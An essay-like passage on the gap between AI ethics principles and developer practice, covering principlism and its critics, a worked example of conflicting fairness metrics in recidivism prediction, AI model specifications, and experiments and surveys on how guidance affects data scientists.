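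Beauchamp and Childress did not expect the principles to decide cases on their own. As Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues explain in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), people who use the principles must make them specific and balance them when they conflict. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. Beneficence favours giving the transfusion, while autonomy favours letting her refuse. A hospital can make autonomy specific with a rule that informed adults capable of deciding may refuse any treatment, which settles most such cases. The doctor still has to weigh the two principles when it is unclear whether the patient is capable of deciding.

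K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert rejected this approach in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), arguing that the principles are at best a checklist of things to consider. A doctor can follow the rule "Do not deceive" directly, but to apply a principle of justice she has to supply her own account of what is just. Because the principles draw on different moral theories with no system to connect them, the list doesn't determine which principle should give way in a conflict. Clouser and Gert also thought that the shared words conceal moral disagreements that people would do better to discuss openly.

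Specification answers part of this objection, since the hospital's staff now have a rule about refusing treatment. But Clouser and Gert could reply that the hospital had to supply its own reasons for the rule, because the word "autonomy" does not contain them. This seems right, and it fits Mittelstadt's view that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification. The objection is weaker against checklists themselves. A welfare team that has been thinking only about fraud might read a list of principles and remember that applicants have an interest in privacy. But the team could not work out from the list how much fraud to tolerate for the sake of that privacy.

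### Three rates that cannot all be equal

A principle of fairness leaves open which kind of equality a tool should satisfy. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied tools that predict reoffending and proved that some attractive kinds of equality cannot hold together when base rates differ between groups.

Suppose a model predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 70 percent of the people it flags reoffend, so its positive predictive value is equal. It also flags 70 percent of the people who reoffend in each group, so its false negative rate is 30 percent in both. The groups differ only in their base rates: 500 people reoffend in group A and 200 in group B.

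In group A, the model flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. They make up 70 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, including 150 of the 500 non-reoffenders. This is a false positive rate of 30 percent. In group B, the model flags 200 people, including 140 of the 200 reoffenders. The other 60 are 7.5 percent of the 800 non-reoffenders. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

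Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from the same counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, which is 3/7 here. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. For group A this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3, and for group B it is 0.25 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075.

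When both groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ, so groups with different base rates (*p*) must have different false positive rates. The only exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Giving judges the raw scores without a threshold doesn't help, because a similar conflict exists between calibration and equal average scores for people with the same outcome, as Kleinberg and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova, proved.

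A developer therefore has to give up at least one equality. The formula gives the price of each choice in this example:

| Rates kept equal | Rate that differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value (70%) and false negatives (30%) | False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| False positives (30%) and false negatives (30%) | Positive predictive value | 70% | 37% |
| Predictive value (70%) and false positives (7.5%) | False negative rate | 82.5% | 30% |

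Her current model may not be able to produce every row, but no model can equalise all three rates. In the top row, the burden falls on members of group A who would not have reoffended. In the middle row, nearly two in three flagged members of group B would not have reoffended. In the bottom row, the model misses more than four fifths of the reoffenders in group A, which is bad for their victims. The principle "be fair" doesn't determine which equality to give up, and people can object to any of the three rows as unfair.

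Knowing what happens to flagged people would help her choose. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every flagged defendant the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With sentences of two years and one year, and the rates in the top row of the table, people in group A who would not reoffend would get an extra 0.225 years on average, or nearly twelve weeks. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as support after release. A false positive then does much less harm, and the people the model missed may have the most reason to complain.

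The principle of avoiding harm also leaves open where to set the threshold for flagging someone as likely to reoffend. Chouldechova mentions estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 10 more reoffenders and wrongly flag 50 more people. If each wrongful flag counts as one unit of harm, the change causes 50 units. It prevents only 26 at a ratio of 2.6, which makes it a mistake, but 150 at a ratio of 15, which makes it clearly worthwhile. Two developers equally committed to avoiding harm could therefore choose different thresholds because they accept different estimates.

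A developer should also check the base rates before she accepts the choice, because uneven policing can distort arrest labels. Correcting the labels might reduce the conflict, but would remove it only if the true base rates were equal.

### Whether principles are useless

Munn (2023) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the many AI principles are largely useless. He calls them meaningless because they are contested or incoherent, isolated because the industry and its education system largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences and they follow corporate agendas.

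Of Munn's charges, only meaninglessness concerns the content of the principles. Toothlessness is a separate problem, since a clear principle could go unenforced and a law could enforce a vague one. "Meaningless" is too strong for fairness. A welfare department that investigated people out of hostility to their religion would be unfair on any reading that a party to the COMPAS dispute would defend. The charge is more accurate for phrases such as "the benefit of humanity". Whittlestone and colleagues remark that most people can agree on such phrases because they carry few if any real commitments. Making a principle more specific often loses it some supporters. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast these phrases with a pledge not to develop technology for autonomous weapons, which guides a company's actions and lets others hold it to account, but applies to one sector and has many opponents.

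Defenders of guidelines accept some of Munn's criticism but deny that it justifies his conclusion. They see guidelines as a young form whose methods can improve, and point out that some newer ones already address his complaints. Faults in the current guidelines don't prove that better ones are impossible, but improving them would mostly mean adding the detail that principles leave out. To let a developer choose between the rows of the table, a guideline would need a rule about error rates as well as a principle of fairness.

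Another defence of principles is that they change a profession's culture. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of autonomy helped to change this. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure that her patient understands the treatment, rather than just collecting a signature. Developers who regularly discuss fairness might similarly notice problems that no rule mentions. This is a plausible use for principles, even if they don't settle engineering choices, but it probably depends on what the organisation does with them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that the mere existence of a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

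Whittlestone and colleagues want to use principles to find tensions, which are conflicts where achieving one important value seems to require giving up another. They criticise a British parliamentary committee for declaring it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose certain diseases more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain their decisions, and patients might reasonably want to use them. If the committee had named the conflict between benefit and explanation, it could have discussed when an unexplained diagnosis is acceptable.

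Some tensions between values are strict, meaning more of one always means less of another, and some exist only because of current technology or institutions. The conflict in the table is partly both. Suppose better data raised the model's predictive value to 90 percent in both groups and cut its false negative rate to 10 percent. The false positive rates would fall to 10 percent in group A and 2.5 percent in group B. The gap between the groups would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, although group A's rate would still be four times as high as group B's. A team might therefore do more good by improving the data than by arguing about which equality to give up. It would still need to decide whether the remaining gap was acceptable. Whittlestone and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements about values may never be fully resolved.

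### Principles for a reader with good judgement

Perhaps general principles are enough if the reader has good judgement. Companies that train language models have to take a position on this because they write instructions for systems that will face circumstances nobody foresaw. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

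This looks like a limited move from rules to principles. The Spec still has a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict, and the update added guidance on context, oversight and side effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain as defaults that people can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Most of the detail removed was about style. A model can often infer the style someone wants from the conversation, and a wrong guess usually does little damage.

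In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He approves of its five values but notes that they frequently conflict. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples help least when the values conflict, which is when guidance is most needed.

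OpenAI had explained a few months earlier why it would not rely on a short list such as "be helpful and safe". In mathematics, where success is objective, intelligence can often replace detailed rules. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, and newer models learn to do this in training. But in ethics, the company wrote, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Honesty can conflict with warmth when a white lie would please someone. The Spec forbids white lies that amount to flattery against the person's interests, though other intelligent people might have allowed some of them.

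Detailed guidance can make up for a reader's lack of skill or record a choice between values, and good judgement can replace only the first kind. An experienced data scientist doesn't need to be told to hold back a test set, but she can't work out from experience which row of the table the city would choose, because equally experienced colleagues would choose differently.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on judgement more openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of following rigid checklists. It also warns that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of that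 person's needs.

Even so, they think clear rules make most sense when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The choice of a fairness metric for a criminal court meets similar conditions. A wrongful detention is a serious error, and competent analysts drew opposite conclusions from the COMPAS data. A vendor also has an incentive to report whichever metric makes its product look best. The argument for judgement therefore supports a fixed rule here, and somebody should choose it before seeing the vendor's results.

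### Stress-testing a written specification

Good judgement is a weaker substitute for detail when capable readers of the same document disagree about what it requires. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested this on an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and one of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote the scales for scoring how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios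 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different behaviour. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative, since the company meant all five to follow the same Spec. Three language models, including one of the five, read the full Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 1.1 percent of randomly sampled scenarios, but in 5.1 percent of those where they had disagreed strongly.

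Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found conflicts within the Spec. Its instruction to assume the best intentions could conflict with its restrictions on dangerous information when a request might come from a legitimate researcher. Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer emphasised social equity and another the market, and both violated the instruction to take an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such questions may have no truly neutral answer.

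The judges often disagreed as well. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of 5,000 answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model had described a simplified method for assessing loan applications. One judge accepted this as educational, but another objected that the answer lacked a warning that it was not professional financial advice. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Spec, not to carelessness.

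Fully compliant answers could also differ greatly in quality. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some models suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others offered no alternatives, yet the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

These percentages don't show how often the Spec fails in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts. When all five models fail, the cause could also be a flaw in their training instead of a contradiction in the text. The disagreement between judges is better evidence that the text left room for interpretation, because all three had the whole document. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when principles conflict or give too little guidance, the people who rate a model's answers and the algorithms that train it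 have substantial discretion over how to apply them. The raters may not realise that they are setting policy.

### What carries over to human developers

Developers are in a similar position to the judges but have less guidance. The judges had a long document with worked examples and still disagreed about roughly three answers in ten. A development team guided only by eleven agreed principles should expect its members to disagree at least as often, however clever or conscientious they are.

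Organisations could test their own guidance in a similar way. Before the welfare team builds anything, the department could write a dozen imaginary cases, such as a model that finds more errors but wrongly flags twice as many single parents. A developer, a caseworker and a lawyer would separately judge whether the department's fairness policy allows each one, and the policy would need a ruling on any case where they disagree. OpenAI's test for a substantive rule is whether one reader can write an answer that another will recognise as clearly following or breaking it, and a fairness policy could meet the same standard. The department could also pair acceptable examples with unacceptable ones, as the Spec does. For example, it might allow a team to choose its fairness metric before testing, but not to test six metrics and report only the best.

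OpenAI's method of getting its models to follow its Spec can't be applied to human developers. The company trains its models towards the document, measures how well they comply and trains them again, and it admits that they still don't fully follow it. A developer may read her employer's principles only once, during her first week. After that, her work is also shaped by a manager, a deadline and colleagues who may never have read them, so better wording alone will probably change her behaviour less than training changes a model's.

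The developer does not need some of the detail that models need. OpenAI includes certain rules because a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. A developer can telephone an investigator, ask a lawyer or wait a day. But her threshold applies to every applicant until somebody changes it, while a model's answer usually affects one conversation. She therefore has more reason to get a ruling on a conflict between values, and more time to ask for one.

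The developer also needs to ask someone who has the right to decide. OpenAI can rank the instructions its models receive because it makes the models, and a dissatisfied user can often choose another product. People who need welfare benefits can't choose another department, which strengthens Narayanan's case for leaving such decisions to democratic politics. The new Spec warns GPT against privately deciding what a person "really" wants or what society should choose. For the developer, good judgement may mean recognising that the choice between the three rows isn't hers and taking the table to the city council.

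## Whether abstraction or working conditions explain the gap

A developer may know that the city council should choose between error rates and still make the choice herself, because the launch is on Friday and the council doesn't meet until next month. More explanation would not help her. Critics of AI ethics disagree about how common her situation is. The abstraction explanation is that guidance changes little because developers can't tell how to follow it. The working-conditions explanation is that they can tell well enough but lack the time, authority, data or incentive to do so.

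One way to test the two explanations is to make guidance more concrete and change nothing else. Suppose the welfare department replaces "avoid unfair outcomes" with "before launch, investigate a random sample of 200 applications and compare the false positive rates for men and women". If abstraction was the obstacle, most teams will now make the comparison. If working conditions were the obstacle, most teams will still skip it, and the few that comply will mainly be those with investigators to spare. The predictions reverse if the department keeps the vague wording but gives its teams an extra month and the power to delay a launch.

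### Codes, reminders and technical advice

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, affects decisions. The ACM had recently updated the code for the first time since 1992. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers how they would act in eleven short scenarios. Some participants read the code first. According to NC State (2018), the researchers' university, the others read only that ethics matter. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

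This result fits both explanations. The code may have been too general to affect anyone's answers, or the participants may already have known what a decent developer would do. The scenarios also left out working conditions, since participants could choose the honest answer without losing a client or missing a deadline. The experiment is good evidence that reading a code once does very little, but it doesn't explain why. In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jan Gogoll and colleagues favour the abstraction explanation, arguing that such codes are "barely able to provide normative orientation" for decisions in software development. They separate the engineer's own decisions from questions of business ethics, which a code for engineers could not settle anyway.

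McNamara and colleagues also had data on whether participants knew of a news story about a similar unethical practice. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software research, those who did were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

A larger experiment measured what engineers built instead of what they said they would do. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found in a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose scores the researchers knew. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the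 rest were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- One group received representative training data.
- A control group received an unrepresentative sample. The trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Biased Programmers?*, calls it a "dataset of convenience" that fits stereotypes about who is good at maths.
- A third group received the unrepresentative sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
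- The last group received the same sample and reminder, along with a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more strongly to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than by reducing their consistent error. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of the group didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

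These results count against the abstraction explanation. The paper described a definite method in plain language, and the engineers had full control over their own programs, yet most did not use the method. Some may have found even plain language too difficult, so understanding could still be part of the problem. Cowgill and colleagues assigned the paper at random but could not control who understood it, so the engineers who understood it may have succeeded simply because they were better programmers.

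The results for data support the working-conditions explanation, since developers often have to use whatever data their employer has. They also suggest that poor data does further harm by discouraging effort, because engineers have less reason to do more work when they expect little from it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But programs written by two men were more likely to make the same errors than programs written by a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy. A manager who hopes to reduce bias by hiring a more diverse group of programmers would therefore also need to combine their programs' predictions.

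### Notices inside the developer's tools

Other researchers have put guidance where developers make their decisions. Many data scientists work in a computational notebook, a program for writing and running code in small steps. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, built an extension that tracks these steps and displays notices about race and gender columns, possible proxies, missing data and differences in performance between groups. They paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The researchers didn't mention fairness in the instructions. They invented the data, in which a lender had approved 13 percent of black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants.

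The participants were randomly divided into three groups of 17. One group saw notices throughout the task, another saw them only near the end, and the third saw none.

| | No notices | Notices near the end | Notices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender as a feature | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Used postcode as a feature | 9 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Deleted all rows with missing data | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
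| Average racial gap in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average racial gap in false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Early notices appear to have more than halved the number of people who used race or gender, whereas late notices made almost no difference. Ignorance doesn't explain this well, because awareness varied much less than behaviour. Seven people in the group without notices described the use of race or gender as problematic, compared with eight in the late group and ten in the early group. One participant who saw the notices late admitted that a model using race and sex "can't be exactly fair", but used race anyway. Another paid them little attention because "they only popped up at the end". Both participants had the information and the authority to act on it, but by then they would have had to redo finished work.

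The notices about postcodes had little effect even when they came early. The obvious response to a warning about a race column is to delete the column, but a developer warned that postcode is correlated with race has to work out why, and whether the model can do without postcode. Several participants asked for more definite advice, and one complained that the notices did not explain how to use the information in a decision. This supports the abstraction explanation, because people changed their behaviour most where the required action was clearest. However, deleting the race column was also the less valuable action, since postcode can still stand in for race.

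The smaller gap in F1 scores is also weak evidence of fairness, because the F1 score measures how closely a model matches the lender's decisions. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's approvals that the lender also approved with the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved. A model that copied the lender perfectly would score 1 for every race, leaving no gap, yet it would approve 13 percent of black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants. The gap in false positive rates hardly differed between the groups. Harrison and colleagues did not test the differences between groups statistically, and they warn that the counts are too small to generalise from.

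The notices made participants more doubtful about their models. Of those who saw none, 47 percent said they would be uncomfortable deploying the model, compared with 65 percent of those who saw notices throughout and 76 percent of those who saw them late. In a company, a developer with such doubts might have no say in whether the model is deployed.

*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* describes an experiment with a similar result. Thirty-four people spent ten minutes building a mortgage model with a simplified tool. Some saw warnings when they selected race, gender or ethnicity, followed by charts explaining the finished model. This group used fewer of these features than people who saw only performance figures. Their models also had smaller gaps between groups in how often they approved suitable applicants, a measure called equal opportunity.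 Since the same people saw both the warnings and the charts, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, studied twelve data scientists with at least five years' experience. Each built one model to predict credit risk and another to predict income, in sessions at least a day apart. Everyone worked without help in the first session. In the second, six first read a short text about discrimination, and the other six used Aequitas, a toolkit that checks a model for bias. The researchers counted how many of twelve responsible practices each person followed, such as examining subgroups in the data. They also calculated the ratio between the disadvantaged group's false discovery rate (the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong) and everyone else's. A ratio of 1 means the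 two rates are equal.

| | Practices followed, of 12 | Ratio of false discovery rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the text | 2.8 → 5.7 | 2.05 → 1.65 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| Before and after the toolkit | 3.7 → 8.2 | 2.45 → 1.18 | 0.61 → 0.58 |

The text doubled the number of practices, but its effect on the ratio could easily be due to chance. The toolkit had a large and statistically significant effect on the ratio, though its users reported considerably more effort. With six people in each group, the study was too small to establish whether accuracy changed.

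None of the twelve participants checked for bias in the first session. After reading the text, which contained no instructions, four of six did. Those four evidently knew how to check and were free to do so, but hadn't thought of it or hadn't considered it important. Both explanations of the gap largely leave out attention, which may be the easiest obstacle to remove.

Two weaknesses in the study probably exaggerate these effects. Because everyone worked without help first, some of the improvement may come from practice. Checking for bias is also one of the twelve practices, so anyone who used the toolkit as intended automatically gained a point.

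The older and newer experiments had fairly similar results for general prompts. Cowgill's reminder and Dong's text both changed how people worked, but neither clearly reduced bias in the results. The results for technical help seem to differ, since most of Cowgill's engineers ignored the paper while Dong's participants made good use of the toolkit. Effort may explain the difference, since engineers had to program the paper's correction themselves, whereas the toolkit did the calculations. Dong and colleagues switched off the notebook's AI assistant. An assistant that could program the correction in a few minutes might make the paper as easy to use as the toolkit, but the engineer would still have to think of asking for it.

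### What practitioners report

Participants in these experiments had no manager who could overrule them and no customer waiting, so the experiments could not detect some of the obstacles that matter in a company. Interviews and surveys cover whole jobs, but they rely on what people say about themselves.

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six more. Ninety-one percent of survey respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically. Privacy and security were the principles their companies most often claimed to follow, at 41 percent, while only 7 percent named autonomy or solidarity. Fewer than two thirds thought they had enough time to consider the ethical implications of their work, knew whom to approach with a concern, or expected anyone to listen.

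These findings support both explanations. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Others couldn't justify the cost of ethical design without a clear return on investment. Of the respondents, 28 percent would have found ethical design specifications useful, but only 13 percent had used any. If abstraction is the main obstacle, 28 percent is surprisingly low, because detailed specifications are the obvious remedy. Some respondents may have skipped the question, which would lower both figures.

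Survey respondents said they were fairly comfortable raising concerns, but interviewees said the opposite. Several interviewees mentioned the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's 2020 departure from Google, which they regarded as retaliation. Only 13 percent of survey respondents thought a company's executives should share responsibility for ethical design, but interviewees stressed that individual developers could do little without support from senior management.

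*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, held with 21 of its own scientists and engineers in early 2021. The interviewers gave them a summary of the government's eight AI principles and asked them to discuss the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18 and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in ten and human-centred values, such as respect for rights and diversity, in only three. Some participants worked on subjects such as agriculture and the environment, where comparisons between groups of people may seldom arise, so the lower count for fairness doesn't necessarily mean that participants cared less about it.

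Practitioners in both studies took privacy seriously. Either explanation would predict this, because privacy has both definite instructions and people who enforce them, so it can't show which of the two matters more. Sanderson and colleagues heard about specific methods, such as removing personal details or training a shared model while leaving the data on separate computers. They also heard about outside pressure from ethics committees that set requirements and clients that restricted access to their data, and one participant said that potential collaborators who didn't trust him would refuse to take part. Morley and colleagues similarly explain the attention to privacy by pointing to data protection law, which companies must follow whatever the cost.

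Incentives can also help by accident. A CSIRO participant who worked with genetic data described a method that never uses a whole genome in one place. His colleagues had adopted it because it was faster, and privacy protection was a side effect.

Most of this evidence is five years old, but more recent interviews produced similar findings. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. They described pressure to work quickly, weak enforcement of ethical standards, and companies that each defined fairness in their own way. Several wanted binding rules like those of the European Union's AI Act, much as Morley's interviewees had wanted enforceable standards. The interviewees also said that good intentions faded during a project because policies were ambiguous and development was fast. This account combines the two explanations,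 and Malone-Gawu cannot separate them with nine interviews.

Self-reports can reveal obstacles that a researcher would not have thought to include in an experiment, such as the fear of retaliation, but they are much less reliable about causes. People tend to blame their circumstances for their own failures, so a developer who never understood the guidance may sincerely blame the deadline. She also can't report a problem she hasn't noticed. In Harrison's experiment, nobody in the group without notices compared the model's errors across races, yet nearly half of them believed their model was the best the data allowed. If an interviewer had asked what kept them from making it fairer, they would hardly have said they forgot to check. Interviews therefore probably overstate the importance of working conditions compared with ignorance and inattention.

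Practitioners may also give the answers they think researchers want. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that their own participants may have done this, and that some may not have understood the questions. Endorsing ethical design in a survey is easy, and the 91 percent endorsement doesn't show what respondents would sacrifice for it.

### Governance and political will

Arriagada-Bruneau concludes that the gap between a sociotechnical approach to bias and its use in practice is mainly a matter of "governance design and political will", not of missing methods or tools. Her analysis of COMPAS includes no new data on what developers know or do.

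The COMPAS case supports part of her conclusion. Because the scoring algorithm was secret, independent researchers couldn't audit it properly, however good their methods were. Clearer instructions to the developer would not have changed the caveats that judges see beside a score or a defendant's right to challenge it, since both are largely outside a developer's control.

Even a review body with full authority over COMPAS would have had to choose a fairness criterion. Arriagada-Bruneau thinks such choices require deliberation rather than calculation. To deliberate properly, the members would need to know whom each option would affect and how, and abstract guidance omits that kind of detail.

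Two cases described earlier also count against the word "mainly". Amsterdam's work on Smart Check suggests that the city had the political will to make the model fair, yet it did not succeed. Arriagada-Bruneau could fairly reply that the city's governance worked to prevent harm, because the city eventually scrapped the system. But that doesn't show that the developers would have learned how to build a fair model under better governance. In the health-care case, outside researchers showed the manufacturer a specific fault in its label, and together they tested a new one that removed most of the racial gap. The manufacturer's willingness mattered, but the company had been selling the algorithm for years without knowing what to correct.

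Her conclusion is more convincing for some decisions than for others. Developers can usually drop a feature, estimate missing values or compare error rates in their own notebooks, and the experiments suggest that timely, specific guidance affects such choices. But developers can't pay for 200 investigations, give applicants a right of appeal or cancel the launch, and for these decisions authority and money are probably the larger obstacles. This may also explain why the experiments and interviews produced different results. The experiments tested only decisions that participants could make at their own computers, while the interviewees described jobs in which other people made many of the important decisions.

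### Vague duties and precise duties

Each obstacle can make the other worse. A vague duty is easy to postpone because no particular day's work violates it. If the welfare team has to "consider fairness" and also deliver a working model by the 30th, it will put the model first every day until then, and may neglect fairness without ever deciding to. This would produce the pattern Malone-Gawu's participants described, in which good intentions faded under ambiguous policies and short deadlines.

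Vague principles can also suit an organisation that doesn't want to pay for changes. Morley and colleagues point out that there are many ethics guides but few systems for checking compliance, so a company can choose whichever guide fits what it already does. A precise rule would make the cost of complying clear, which gives such a company a reason to leave its principles abstract. In that case, the abstraction is partly a result of working conditions.

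A more precise policy can improve a developer's position. If the department's policy requires comparing error rates on 200 randomly chosen applications, the lead developer can show her manager the rule and ask for the investigators' time. If he refuses, she can record his decision and others can question it. Under the vague policy, skipping the comparison would have looked like her own oversight.

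Precise duties can still fail. Cowgill's engineers received specific advice and mostly didn't follow it, and several people in Harrison's experiment dropped race but kept the postcode. A team under pressure will tend to satisfy a precise rule with as little work as possible. The department can make this harder by having someone outside the team check the result, though that again requires money and authority.

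None of these experiments varied both the guidance and the conditions under which people had to follow it. A large employer could do so by randomly dividing 80 development teams into four groups of 20. Two groups would get the employer's usual principles, and the other two would get a specific procedure. One group in each pair would also get an extra week and the power to delay a launch. Suppose 10 percent of teams with neither change compared error rates before launch, 20 percent of those with only the procedure, 20 percent of those with only the extra time and power, and 70 percent of those with both. Each change alone would have added 10 percentage points, but together they would have added 60. An employer that tested only one change would have wrongly concluded that it was hardly worth making.

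## Deriving requirements from values step by step

If an employer gives its teams a specific procedure, someone has to write it. The procedure is easier to defend if she starts from a value, such as fairness, and makes it more definite in stages, with a reason for each stage. If she instead copied a fairness metric from a software library, she could not explain to a developer why the teams should use that metric and not another.

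Teams seem to rarely derive requirements from values step by step. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the same 21 CSIRO interviews as Sanderson and colleagues and found that projects either omitted ethical requirements or mostly stated them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. One interviewee, describing a project to forecast grass yields, said that people feel good about work that helps the environment. Lu and colleagues cite this as an example of a principle stated only as an objective, with nothing for the team to test.

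### Specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson defined specification in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). He wanted an alternative to two familiar ways of using principles. One is to deduce the right action from a principle, which is difficult when the principle is as general as "be just". The other is to weigh conflicting principles by intuition, which he considered arbitrary.

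As Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains the definition, one norm specifies another if it meets three conditions:

- Whatever satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, when both are read as having no exceptions.
- The specific norm adds substance, by stating what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom.
- The additions are relevant to the general norm.

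For example, a hospital can specify respect for autonomy as a duty to follow the instructions that patients wrote before they lost competence.

Most rules about fair software fail the first condition, which is a strict test of whether a rule is faithful to its value. Suppose an employer specifies "treat applicants fairly" as "do not reject qualified women more often than qualified men". The employer could obey this rule and still discriminate by race, so obeying it doesn't guarantee fairness. Adding rules about race, disability and appeals would bring the employer closer, but nobody could be sure the list was complete. A developer whose model satisfies such a rule has therefore avoided one kind of unfairness but hasn't shown that the model is fair.

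Furlan doubts that specification avoids the problems of intuition. People can specify the same principle in many ways, and to choose between them they seem to need a prior view about which principle should give way. This is a fair objection. If an employer defines "qualified" to include working nights at short notice, it has already ranked its own convenience above the prospects of many parents. Specification still requires that judgement, but puts it in writing, so other people can dispute it.

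He also thinks Richardson's two requirements are incompatible, since a specified norm must satisfy the original and yet change its content enough to end a conflict. This objection is a useful warning for design teams. Suppose fairness at first required a person to read every application, and the team drops this requirement because it slows down hiring. Fairness and speed no longer conflict, but the team has weakened the norm and shouldn't call the result a specification of it.

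Furlan mainly argues that no finite set of rules can capture a moral concept. He quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however carefully someone drafts a code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Rules for one hiring model have far fewer cases to cover than a moral theory, so their gaps should do less damage. But they will still miss some cases, such as an applicant who learned to manage people by running a refugee camp. The rules should name someone who may depart from them and must record why.

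### The values hierarchy

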